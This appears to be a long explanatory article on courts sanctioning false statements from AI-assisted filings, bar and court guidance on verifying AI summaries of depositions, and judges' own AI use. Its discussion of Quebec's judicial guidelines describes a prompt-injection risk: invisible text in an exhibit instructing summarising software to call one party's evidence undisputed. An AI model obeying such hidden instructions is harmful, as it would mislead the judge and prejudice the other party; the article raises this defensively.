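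Rule 56(h) better fits a case like *Pauliah*, where the false statements were in a declaration, but it requires bad faith or an intention only to delay. A person who carelessly trusts a summary does not obviously act in bad faith. Reeves criticised a failure to check, which suggests that signing 40 pages of quoted testimony unread can be reckless enough to meet that standard. Another judge might require more, especially for one mistaken paraphrase in an otherwise accurate declaration.

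A court's inherent power comes from its need to control its own proceedings rather than from written rules. Judges use it when the rules do not cover the conduct or do not allow a suitable penalty. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Robert Numbers relied on it to reprimand a former federal prosecutor, Rudy Renfer, for a brief that contained invented quotations and misstated court decisions. Renfer had drafted the brief with AI and failed to verify its contents.

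### Misdescribed records in *Whiting v. City of Athens*

In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, sanctioned Glenn Whiting's lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, in an opinion by Judge Bush. Whiting had sued the city of Athens, Tennessee, and several officials in a dispute that grew out of the city's 2022 fireworks show. He lost and brought three appeals. A footnote in one of the city's briefs suggested that some of his lawyers' citations were false.

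The court found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact. Seven of the 27 entries in the opinion's appendix concern the record of the case, although news coverage concentrated on the non-existent cases. For example, the lawyers cited a paragraph of Whiting's own complaint for the claim that people had to park on highways, but the paragraph did not mention this. They also cited an exhibit as showing that the city had scared someone out of suing, but the exhibit did not show that.

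In one misquotation, Whiting's lawyers presented the city as arguing that he had not filed any response, and then called that statement a lie. The city had argued that he gave up an objection because he "did [not] timely file a response". Someone working from a summary that left out the word "timely" could make the same accusation in good faith.

Another misstatement was central to one of the appeals. The lawyers argued that the trial judge had sanctioned them without warning and on the judge's own initiative, but the city had filed a motion expressly asking for those sanctions, which put the lawyers on notice. Bush treated this misrepresentation of the record as a reason, separate from the invented cases, for finding that appeal frivolous. *Whiting* is therefore useful authority for punishing a false account of a case file even when every legal citation is real.

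The court did not decide whether AI had produced any of the errors. It had issued an order asking the lawyers whether they used generative AI, who wrote the briefs and how they checked the citations. They refused to answer, arguing among other things that the order was void because the court clerk had signed it. Bush rejected that argument and a claim that the questions invaded legal privilege. He quoted earlier rulings about AI, but the court based the sanctions on the content of the briefs and the lawyers' conduct.

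Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* nevertheless introduced the decision as one about AI-hallucinated cases. AI is a likely explanation, but the ruling is broader because the court made no finding on that point. The same misstatement would be just as false if it came from a paralegal's handwritten digest. The other side does not have to prove what software someone used, and a lawyer gains nothing by refusing to disclose it.

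The Bush ruling counted only clear misrepresentations, not typos, sloppy citations or arguable errors. An answer that the technician never gave would clearly qualify. Sanctions give the least protection against subtler errors, such as a brief that reports her "Not that I recall" as "did not inspect", which a judge might well regard as loose advocacy and correct without punishing anyone.

### Arguing from an AI tool in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel*

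In *Huffman v. U.S. Steel*, a disability discrimination case in Illinois, the plaintiff's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, used AI during a hearing. When Judge Nancy Rosenstengel asked him a question, he requested a moment to type notes into his "system", which he said "pulls up my record for me". Rosenstengel agreed because she valued accuracy. He then read most of his answer from the device, according to *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026), which quotes Rosenstengel's order of November 30, 2026.

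The same thing happened after each question. Rosenstengel eventually asked whether he was using AI, and Applewhite readily said he was. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it. She wrote in her order that he showed no sign of assessing whether the answers were accurate or helped his client.

Rosenstengel imposed no sanction, but she added a rule to her courtroom guidelines that forbids lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI while presenting an argument or during a trial. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) describes the rule as a bar on using AI to formulate answers in real time.

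She criticized the lack of checking, and the passages of the order that Wilkins quotes do not identify any false statement about the evidence. *Huffman* is therefore weaker authority on invented facts than *Pauliah* or *Whiting*, but it shows why live use is risky. A lawyer preparing a brief can compare a summary with the transcript before filing, and the opponent can do the same before replying. At a hearing, the judge may rely on an answer within seconds, and the opposing lawyer would have to remember the transcript well enough to object.

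Rule 11 would have been an awkward basis for punishing a false spoken answer. It covers written papers and a lawyer's later arguments for them in court, but its official notes exclude new points that a lawyer first raises aloud. A judge would probably have to use the court's inherent power and find bad faith. Ignoring a direct instruction to stop using AI would help to establish bad faith.

The new rule leaves a large gap, however. A lawyer in Rosenstengel's court can apparently still prepare an AI summary the night before, print it and argue from the printout. An error in the summary would mislead the judge just as much, although the lawyer would have time to find the error beforehand.

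### How many cases concern facts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the standard count of court decisions about AI-generated false material in a public database. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. By November 23, 2026, it contained 2,334 cases worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks).

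The database covers the United States, where court documents are easier to obtain, better than other countries. A separate tracker by the English barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed and suspected UK cases in October 2026 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin labels each entry by what was false, but there does not seem to be a published total for factual errors. Among about fifty decisions dated November 4 to 17, 2025, two (about 4%) carry the label for false or misrepresented "exhibits or submissions". The rest overwhelmingly concern case law, statutes and other legal sources. Two cases from a single fortnight are far too few for a reliable percentage. If opponents catch invented cases more often than invented testimony, the true share of factual errors is also higher than the database shows.

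Both of those cases came from outside the United States. In *Cohen v. State of Israel*, a lawyer's filings misrepresented an exhibit or submission and cited an invented case. The Jerusalem District Court disregarded the AI-generated material, ordered corrections and imposed costs of 4,000 shekels. In the other case, a regional court in Darmstadt, Germany, reduced an expert's fee to zero over fabricated material that it attributed to AI. Withholding the fee is a fitting remedy because the expert was supposed to give the court reliable work and did not.

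US courts have also started to ask about unsupported statements other than legal citations. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod describes an order in which the Fifth Circuit required a lawyer to justify quotations, citations and "assertions" that lacked support. Such wording can cover a false account of a transcript as easily as an invented case.

### What makes a sanction heavier or lighter

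Sanction amounts vary widely, and the largest do not seem to be for invented facts. In the same month as *Pauliah*, Aycock ordered a lawyer in Mississippi's other federal district to pay more than $20,000 over invented cases and quotations, five times what Begley had to pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). The comparison is imperfect because payments often depend on how much time the other side spent exposing the errors. But a false quotation from a witness is at least as serious as one from a judge, because the court can more easily look up the judge's words.

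The monetary sanctions in *Whiting* were larger. Irion and Egli each had to pay the court $15,000, and together they owed the city's reasonable legal fees for three appeals and double its other recoverable costs. The court also sent the opinion to its chief judge to consider discipline. It chose not to sanction Whiting himself because it had no evidence that he took part, whereas Pauliah had used the AI and signed the result.

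The sanctions in *Whiting* were severe in large part because of the lawyers' records and their response to being caught. Both had faced discipline for dishonesty towards courts, and they were already appealing sanctions when they filed the false briefs. They then refused to answer the court's questions and accused it of conspiring to harass them. Bush contrasted them with the many litigants who had apologised.

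An apology can influence whether a court imposes sanctions. In one case in Charlotin's database, a Minnesota man representing himself against Citibank admitted that an AI drafting tool had supplied cases that did not exist. The judge dismissed his complaint but declined to impose Rule 11 sanctions, citing his apology and proportionality. In a California case, a lawyer who had corrected later briefs received only an admonishment.

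Judges also consider the consequences an offender has already faced. In *Fivehouse*, Judge Numbers wrote that Renfer's lack of candour and position of trust as a prosecutor would ordinarily justify serious sanctions. He limited the penalty to a public reprimand because Renfer had already suffered professional consequences.

Other sanctions can hurt more than a fine. Aycock barred the two out-of-state lawyers in her case from appearing in her district for two years, in addition to payments of $2,500 and $3,500. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in the Northern District of Alabama, lawyers defending a former state prisons commissioner admitted that ChatGPT had invented citations in two motions. Bush lists the ruling among those that imposed harsher measures than fines, such as disqualifying lawyers or dismissing cases. Such measures can also harm a client who did nothing wrong.

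Canadian tribunals have generally ordered smaller payments. In June 2026, a lawyer who had used invented citations before Ontario's Law Society Tribunal had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert described as the highest such amount in the country (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

### Whether sanctions deter

Bush justified the $15,000 penalties partly by saying that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate", citing the steady flow of new cases. That inference is shaky because lawyers' use of AI was growing quickly over the same period, so the number of cases could rise even if fines made each lawyer more careful.

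A week after *Whiting*, six American courts issued opinions on a single day that noted false citations or quotations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026). Four of the six cases involved lawyers. These cases are weak evidence of whether *Whiting* deterred lawyers, because the lawyers had probably filed their briefs before they could have read it.

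The number of cases logged each quarter has since fallen. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By November 23 he had logged 117 for the fourth, a pace that would produce about 200 by the end of December, although late additions could raise the total. A drop in lawyers' use of AI is unlikely to explain the decline. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

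Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. But judging by the findings in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, free and low-cost models are probably inventing no less legal material than before. People without lawyers, who account for most of the cases, are presumably the most likely to use those models. Greater caution, perhaps partly from fear of sanctions, may therefore explain some of the decline, though the counts cannot separate these causes.

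They also barely cover invented testimony. A fine deters only people who expect to be caught, and a lawyer who misquotes an unfiled transcript is less likely to be caught than one who cites a non-existent case. Technical checks are also less useful for testimony, because an AI tool can search public databases before it cites a decision but can check a witness's words only if someone has given it the transcript.

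## What lawyers must check before relying on a summary

Courts impose sanctions after a lawyer has put a false statement before them, but professional conduct rules apply earlier. The rules also cover summaries that no judge sees, such as one used to advise a client on a settlement offer. They don't specify how much of a transcript a lawyer must read. Bar associations and courts have tried to explain what the rules require when AI is involved, but they have focused mostly on invented case law.

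### The duties behind the guidance

Each US state has its own binding rules of professional conduct, usually modelled on those published by the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body. Four duties in these rules matter most for summaries.

Rule 1.1, on competence, requires lawyers to bring the skill, thoroughness and preparation that the client's work reasonably needs, and to understand the technology they use. Under Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, they must know who will be able to see a transcript and whether the vendor will train software on it before they upload it.

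Rule 3.3, on candour to the court, bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law and requires a lawyer who learns that an earlier statement was materially false to correct it. A lawyer who honestly repeats a false summary has therefore probably breached the duty of competence but not candour, unless they discover the mistake and stay silent. Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes a Colorado lawyer who found out that AI had invented citations in a motion and did not tell the court. Colorado disciplined the lawyer for lack of candour as well as for failing to check.

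Rules 5.1 and 5.3, on supervision, make senior lawyers responsible for training colleagues and reviewing their work. In one of the Washington committee's fictional examples, a partner introduces an AI tool to her firm with a brief email, then gives a colleague's AI-drafted motion "a cursory glance" before filing it. The committee faults both the training and the review. It also reads Rule 5.3 as covering human assistants and vendors, not software, so the lawyer's own duty of competence directly governs the use of an AI summary.

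### How much checking a task needs

The ABA's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI (GAI) in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. It wrote that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". It suggested that less checking may be enough for a tool designed for legal work, particularly if a lawyer's past experience gives good reason to trust the results.

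In one of its examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer does not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared those summaries with the contracts and found them accurate.

Testing a summary tool on a sample is less reliable for depositions than for contracts. Contracts in a batch often follow a template, so a test on twenty of them is good evidence of how the tool will handle the next one. Witnesses vary much more. A tool that does well with an engineer who gives short, definite answers may do badly with a nervous witness who keeps correcting herself. The vendor may also have changed the model since the test.

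Good past results can also make lawyers careless. Lola, another of the Washington committee's fictional lawyers, has become "complacent" about checking a tool that her firm has tested and that mostly performs well. The committee uses her story mainly to illustrate a failure to tell the client about AI, but her experience with the tool is the kind that would justify less checking under Opinion 512.

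Neither opinion is binding. According to a note at the end of the Washington opinion, it reflects an ethics committee's views and is not the bar association's official position. But the conduct rules that the opinions interpret do bind lawyers, so a state can discipline a lawyer for relying on an unchecked summary even if no opinion mentions summaries.

### Guidance that mentions summaries

The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued in December 2025, covers AI tools that record, transcribe and summarise conversations between lawyers and clients. According to Ezel's *NYC-BAR 2025-12-22*, a vendor's digest of the opinion, the lawyer must get the client's consent before recording and must independently verify any AI transcript or summary before relying on it. The digest recommends checking promptly, while the details are fresh. Prompt checking matters more for a client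 call than for a deposition, because a deposition's certified transcript will still be available years later, whereas the firm may have deleted the audio of the call.

Lawyers have less control when the client runs the tool. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Is Your AI Meeting Assistant an Ethics Violation Waiting to Happen* (2026) reports two of the committee's suggestions. The lawyer can ask the client not to record, or can add a term to the engagement letter saying that an AI summary is not binding unless the client promptly gives it to the lawyer for review. Without such a term, a client might later rely on a summary of the lawyer's advice that the lawyer has never seen.

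The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (August 2026) covers conversations with people who are not clients, which would include potential witnesses. Lawyers may use AI to record and summarise these conversations with permission, but Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls* reported that the association warned that this did not mean they should. This opinion and the association's 2025 opinion are both advisory. 2Civility, an Illinois site on legal professionalism, says the 2025 opinion does not bind Illinois lawyers but considers it relevant to them.

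The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, approved on October 31, 2026, include one guideline on verifying AI-assisted work and another on recording, transcribing and summarising conversations. The guidelines are advisory because the association is voluntary.

In Canada, law societies regulate lawyers, and most have published guidance on generative AI. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Guidelines Regarding Lawyers' Use of AI* (2025), a table of Canadian rules, shows that much of this guidance explains how existing codes of conduct apply, and those codes are binding even where the guidance is not. *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Court Users*, from the national Action Committee on Modernizing Court Operations, recommends that courts remind users to confirm the accuracy of everything they submit and suggests that courts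 expect more of lawyers than of people representing themselves. But it excludes matters of evidence, so it offers little help with a disputed summary of testimony.

In England and Wales, the High Court ruled in *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025) that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The case concerned invented legal authorities, not testimony, but the duties behind the ruling are binding and also forbid lawyers from misleading the court about facts.

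In Australia, a practice note of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in force since February 2025, expressly allows lawyers to use generative AI to summarise documents and transcripts. The note forbids using AI to generate the content of affidavits and witness statements, and an affidavit must state that AI was not used in this way. The note binds people litigating in that court, and the declaration in *Pauliah* would have broken it.

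### Disclosure rules and accuracy rules

Some courts require a party to disclose AI use. Others require only that the filing be accurate, whatever software the party used.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), a notice from Canada's Federal Court, requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any document that is prepared for litigation, submitted to the court and contains content generated directly by AI. The declaration can name the paragraphs concerned. The court compares the AI's role to that of a co-author, so a party need not declare software that only suggested changes for a person to consider. Voice recognition is also exempt. A declaration does not by itself count against the party, and whoever signs the document remains responsible for its accuracy.

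Many parties did not comply at first. Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube* reported that ten months after the first version of the notice, the court posted videos of judges explaining how to follow it. The American College of Trial Lawyers records that guidelines from June 2025 added consequences for ignoring the notice. A party or lawyer may have to pay costs or explain why the court should not hold them in contempt.

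When the Federal Court introduced its requirement to declare the use of generative AI, the lawyer Barry Sookman objected in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI* that he saw no convincing reason for a declaration if a person had properly verified the content. His objection is persuasive for case law, which a judge can look up anyway, but less so for testimony, because the judge does not have the transcript and a declaration might prompt the opposing lawyer to check it. Declarations will become less useful for this purpose as AI use spreads and more filings carry them.

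New York's state courts, by contrast, have moved away from requiring parties to disclose AI use. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) described a patchwork of orders from individual judges, some of which required disclosure. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) then introduced Part 161 of the court rules. Under Part 161, the state courts' official policy since June 1, 2026 has been that parties should not have to disclose AI use, because their duties are the same whether they use AI or not.

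Part 161 includes a model rule under which anyone who signs an AI-assisted paper certifies that they have reviewed it and that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Invented testimony would count as "other material". The New York Unified Court System's announcement, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026), describes this review as a requirement for lawyers generally, but in the order itself it is part of the model rule, which each court may adopt or ignore. Under older state rules, a signature already certifies that a paper contains no false material statement of fact.

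Accuracy rules differ in whether they cover facts:

- The federal Tenth Circuit will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from the start of 2027 the court may respond to violations by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived or even dismissing the appeal. A paraphrase of testimony is not a quotation, so "did not inspect the valve" may escape the certification.
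- Connecticut's judges included evidence. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a June 2026 requirement to verify citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI, with sanctions that could end a case.
- Under Florida's rule on legal authorities, the lawyer's signature counts as the verification, as State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch* explains. Ontario's certification also concerns authorities.
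- The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal holds participants responsible for the "content, completeness, and accuracy" of what they submit, according to the American College of Trial Lawyers. "Completeness" is the only word in any of these rules that plainly suggests omissions.

### Summaries that nobody files

A lawyer who reads an AI summary of a deposition, never shows it to anyone, and writes a brief without copying from it may still have to disclose the summary. This depends on whether the court's rule applies to the text of the filing or to the work done to prepare it.

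| Court | What the party must disclose | Does this cover the private summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada | Content that AI generated directly in a filed document | No, unless its text ends up in the brief |
| Manitoba Court of King's Bench | How the party used AI in preparing filed materials | Probably |
| Supreme Court of Yukon | Any AI tool relied on for legal research or submissions, and its purpose | Probably, if the brief depends on the summary |
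| New York courts under Part 161 | Nothing | No |

Manitoba's wording is broad enough to cover a summary that shaped the brief, but others probably won't find out about the summary unless the lawyer mentions it. A close paraphrase is harder to classify in the Federal Court. If the lawyer reworded twenty statements from the summary and added nothing, the AI was arguably a co-author, even though a person typed every word.

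Some American judges' disclosure orders may also cover preparatory work. A tracker by the law firm Ropes & Gray suggests that Judge Broderick's standing order in New York could require disclosure of generative AI used at any preparatory stage except research. Summarising a deposition may not count as research, so a cautious lawyer in that courtroom would disclose using AI for it. By contrast, in October 2026 a superior court in Cherokee County, Georgia, adopted a disclosure rule for motions after someone used AI to draft them in a murder case, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026).

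Esquire Solutions, which sells deposition services, concludes in *New York's Part 161 Will Reshape AI Use in Depositions* that summaries kept as a lawyer's private working material seem to fall outside Part 161's certification requirement. Once the material appears in a filing, the lawyer who signs must verify it. This seems right, but it leaves a large gap. A summary can lead a lawyer to accept a poor settlement or not to call a helpful witness, and because neither decision involves a certified filing, only the general duty of competence applies.

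### Checking a summary of a 300-page deposition

Suppose the transcript of the technician's deposition in the valve case is 300 pages long. On page 90 the lawyer asks whether she inspected the valve, and she answers, "Not that I recall." On page 240 the lawyer shows her a maintenance log, and she says, "That's my signature, so I must have checked it." The AI summary contains 120 statements, each citing about ten lines. One reads "Witness did not inspect the valve" and cites page 90. The summary leaves out her testimony on page 240.

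The surest check is to read the whole transcript. A 300-page transcript takes five hours to read, at 250 words a page and 250 words a minute. An attentive reader would find both problems, especially if they noted the important testimony before opening the summary, because the summary might influence what they consider important.

Checking every cited passage takes about two hours at a minute each. It exposes fabricated statements, wrong page numbers and questions presented as answers. It would also show that page 90 does not support "did not inspect", and the lawyer would change the statement to "does not recall inspecting the valve". But the citations cover at most 1,200 of the transcript's 7,500 lines (16%, assuming 25 lines a page), and the lawyer would have no reason to turn to page 240. The new statement would be accurate for page 90 but misleading about the witness's testimony as a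 whole.

Sampling is faster. A lawyer who checks 30 of the 120 statements at random has a 25% chance of picking the one about the valve. If three statements were wrong, the sample would miss all three about 42% of the time. If nine were wrong, it would still miss all nine about 7% of the time. A clean sample is therefore decent evidence that the summary does not contain many errors, but it provides little evidence about any one statement the lawyer did not check.

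To look for omissions, the lawyer has to sample the transcript instead of the summary. A lawyer who reads 30 random pages of a 300-page transcript has a 10% chance of seeing any given page.

| Method | Rough time | Overstated answer on page 90 | Omitted answer on page 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole transcript | 5 hours | Found | Found |
| Check every cited passage | 2 hours | Found | Missed |
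| Check 30 random statements | 30 minutes | 25% chance | Missed |
| Read 30 random pages | 30 minutes | 10% chance | 10% chance |
| Search for key words | A few minutes | Probably found | Depends on the words |

A lawyer can quickly add a keyword search to any of these methods. Searching for "log" or "signature" would probably find page 240, but "valve" or "inspect" might not, since her answer contains neither word. A lawyer who knows the case can choose better search terms.

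### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Lawyers may object that full checking defeats the purpose of the software. Reading ten depositions of this length would take 50 hours, at five hours each, and a lawyer who had read them all would have less need for summaries.

Reading the full record to check an AI summary reduces the time saved, but it is still quicker than writing a summary from scratch. At the paralegal's pace in the trade estimate, summarising 300 pages would take about twelve hours. Using an AI summary and reading all 300 pages would save around seven of those hours, or fewer if the estimate is too high.

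The amount of checking should depend on how the lawyer will use the summary, as Opinion 512 allows. A lawyer deciding which of sixty transcripts to read first can reasonably use unchecked summaries, along with a few keyword searches in case a summary has left out something important. A lawyer who wants to quote or describe an answer in a brief should at least check that passage of the transcript and the pages around it, and would be wise to search for later testimony on the same point.

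Claims that something is absent need the most checking. Suppose the worker's lawyer writes, "The technician gave no testimony that she inspected the valve." Citing individual pages cannot establish this, because the claim depends on all 300 pages of the transcript. In this case, page 240 contradicts it. Such claims are common in requests for summary judgment, where one side often argues that the other has no evidence on some point. A lawyer should not make such a claim without reading the transcript or having someone reliable read it.

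Settlement advice also deserves more checking than the disclosure and certification rules suggest, because the opposing lawyer can point out testimony omitted from a brief but never sees private advice to the client. The advising lawyer should at least read all the testimony on the disputed issues, which may be most of a short deposition but only a third of a long one.

Varying the standard of checking creates a risk when a summary is reused for another purpose. A lawyer may make a summary just to sort transcripts, and a colleague who finds it later may assume somebody checked it thoroughly enough to cite in a brief. Firms could reduce the risk by marking each summary with who checked it, how and for what purpose.

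Billing also affects how much checking lawyers do. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the New York State guidelines tell lawyers not to charge clients for time that AI saved. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) reports that they can bill for checking the AI's work. Washington's committee takes a similar view. In its example, a lawyer who spends two hours on a contract, including reviewing the AI's analysis, may bill for those two hours but not for the ten she thinks the work would have taken without AI. Lawyers who charge by the hour can therefore be paid for checking a summary against the record. An injured worker's lawyer often works for a share of the compensation instead, and earns nothing extra for that time.

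## Judges and officials who work from AI summaries

When a lawyer misdescribes a deposition, the opposing lawyer normally has a chance to challenge the mistake before it affects a ruling. If the worker's lawyer in the valve case writes that the technician did not inspect the valve, the company's lawyer can point to page 240, where the technician recognised her signature on the maintenance log. But if the judge uses AI to summarise the same transcript in chambers, neither side will see the summary, so neither can object to what it leaves out.

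The parties still give the judge some protection, since one of their briefs will probably cite page 240. An official who decides an asylum or benefits claim often has no such help, because there is usually no opposing side and the applicant may not have a lawyer.

A summary can also influence how a decision-maker reads the source. A judge who has read "Witness did not inspect the valve" may turn to page 90, find an answer that roughly fits, and stop, whereas a judge who started with the transcript would be more likely to keep looking. The first judge's mistake is hard to correct because that judge has checked the source and believes it supports the summary.

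### The Wingate and Neals orders

On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a restraining order that paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The defendants asked Wingate to correct errors in the order, and he replaced it three days later.

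Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chair, asked whether AI had played a part. In a letter dated October 21, Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket" and had not entered any sealed or confidential information. The docket is the court's record of filings in a case, so the clerk was using AI for something close to a case summary.

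Wingate's letter does not list the errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* combines the errors in his order and another judge's into one list, which includes misquoted state law, references to people who did not appear in the case and fake quotes attributed to defendants. The fake quotes match a complaint about the other judge's opinion, so the misquoted state law and the references to people not in the case were presumably in Wingate's order, which concerned a state law.

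Wingate said his chambers should never have posted the document, an early draft that had skipped the usual reviews. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight". He had called the mistakes "clerical" in an August order, and he explained in the letter that he meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in core legal reasoning. But a restraining order depends on who is asking for protection and what harm they face, so a false account of the people involved can matter as much as a legal error.

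A second law clerk must now review every draft independently before it reaches Wingate, and staff attach a printout of each cited case to the final draft. The printouts would expose invented case law, but the errors attributed to this order concerned a statute and the people in the case. The second clerk would have to compare the draft's factual statements with the filings to catch those errors.

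Grassley also wanted the original order back on the docket. Wingate refused because he feared that people, especially those without lawyers, might cite it. The clerk's office keeps a copy, and another is an exhibit to a later motion.

The other judge was Julien Neals of New Jersey, who withdrew a June 30, 2025 opinion in a securities case against CorMedix. Grassley (2025) listed the defendants' complaints, including statements attributed to them that they said they had never made, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated case outcomes. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that his chambers had released the draft by mistake before its usual review. He had banned such use only verbally, and has since put the ban in writing.

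The Neals case involved research, not summarising. In both cases, though, the parties found the errors because the judge had published them and the parties knew the file. If Wingate's clerk had instead relied on a summary that omitted an important declaration, and had then written an order with no false statements in it, the defendants would have had much less evidence of a mistake.

### What guidance allows judges to do

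Eleven days after Wingate's order, the US federal courts received interim guidance on AI, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described in a letter to Grassley. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that they independently verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. It also encourages each court to consider defining which tasks staff may use approved tools for.

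These recommendations are general. A judge could follow the advice on delegation and still read a summary instead of a 300-page transcript. The advice on verification would prevent that only if "independently verify" means comparing the summary with the transcript.

*Is AI judging me?*, a survey of court policies by the law firm Torys, describes the first AI guidance for judges in England and Wales, from December 2023, which accepted that AI can help with summarising. The October 2025 revision kept summarising among the potentially useful tasks, with a reminder to make sure the summary is accurate.

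In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), the UK tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed in his decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He thought the case suitable because it was a procedural dispute that he could decide from written arguments, without judging a witness's honesty. The valve case would be less suitable because it depends on what a witness meant.

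Quebec's courts have taken the most restrictive approach. They issued joint guidelines in September 2026, after a press report that a Quebec judgment had cited non-existent cases. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), the guidelines bar judges from using AI to assess evidence or credibility, or for "interpreting the relevance of facts". Judges remain fully responsible for accuracy, and "no error can be attributed to the tool used".

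A Quebec judge may still use AI for a strictly descriptive summary, which restates who said what and in what order without interpreting it. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), Toronto lawyer Dmitry Shniger argues that this line between description and interpretation is unworkable and doesn't account for AI's real strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies.

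Shniger is right that the line is hard to apply, and the problem arises even before anyone looks for inconsistencies. When software reduces 300 pages to three, it selects what matters, and the guidelines reserve that decision for the judge.

His preferred use carries its own risk, because software that reports that the technician contradicted herself has already partly assessed her credibility. But a warning such as "compare page 90 with page 240" would direct the judge to both passages, which may be safer than a smooth summary of either. The guidelines already let judges use AI to find information within specified sources, and this permission may prove more useful than the one for summaries.

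Other restrictions leave judges with little to summarise. They may not give AI their notes on a current case, and they should exclude anything that might be confidential. They also may not upload documents from the parties without first checking them for hidden instructions. A party could, for example, use invisible text in an exhibit to instruct the software to describe that party's evidence as undisputed. Shniger complains that the guidelines do not explain how to check for hidden instructions. The courts had no approved, secure AI tool when they issued the guidelines, which helps to explain their caution.

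The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, has taken the opposite approach. The first edition of its *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) prohibits judges from delegating decisions to anyone or anything, including a law clerk or a computer program. It mentions AI summaries only as a security risk, because videoconferencing software can summarise confidential meetings. It also calls for verification "to the greatest extent possible – if at all possible", and a footnote warns that people may become unable to verify the output of more advanced models. In a 2026 survey by Canadian Lawyer, eleven courts said the principles in these guidelines shaped their judges' approach to generative AI.

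*Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reported that the second edition, published on October 20, 2026, encourages judges to use AI to support their work. The edition's appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. A week later, *Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026), a column for the legal magazine Slaw, praised the council's engagement with AI and discussed summarising in particular.

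*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) argues that judges in the United States have only unsatisfactory AI options, and proposes that the judiciary run a secure environment where judges can test the most advanced models. Such tests could measure how often a summary tool omits important testimony from real case files, before any judge relies on it.

### The comparison with law clerks

The Canadian council's second edition says that individual judges will not typically need to disclose their use of AI, just as they do not need to disclose help from a law clerk. Judges have long read clerks' memoranda summarizing the briefs and the evidence. The parties do not normally see these memoranda, and a tired clerk can miss a page as easily as software can.

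The volume of material is also a good reason for judges to use AI summaries. A judge without time to read every transcript may rely on excerpts that each side chose to help its case. A summary of the whole transcript could include testimony that neither brief mentions. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who tracks AI-invented citations in Canadian cases, asked Mach why only "Bay Street", home to Toronto's big law firms, should benefit from AI. If both sides' lawyers use these tools to search a huge file, a judge without them is at a disadvantage.

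However, a judge can ask a clerk whether they read the whole transcript, and learns over the months where that clerk tends to be careless. If the judge asks a chatbot the same question, the answer is only more generated text. An AI tool's errors can also spread further than a clerk's, which affect one judge's cases. A tool that tends to drop expressions of doubt will do so for every judge who uses it.

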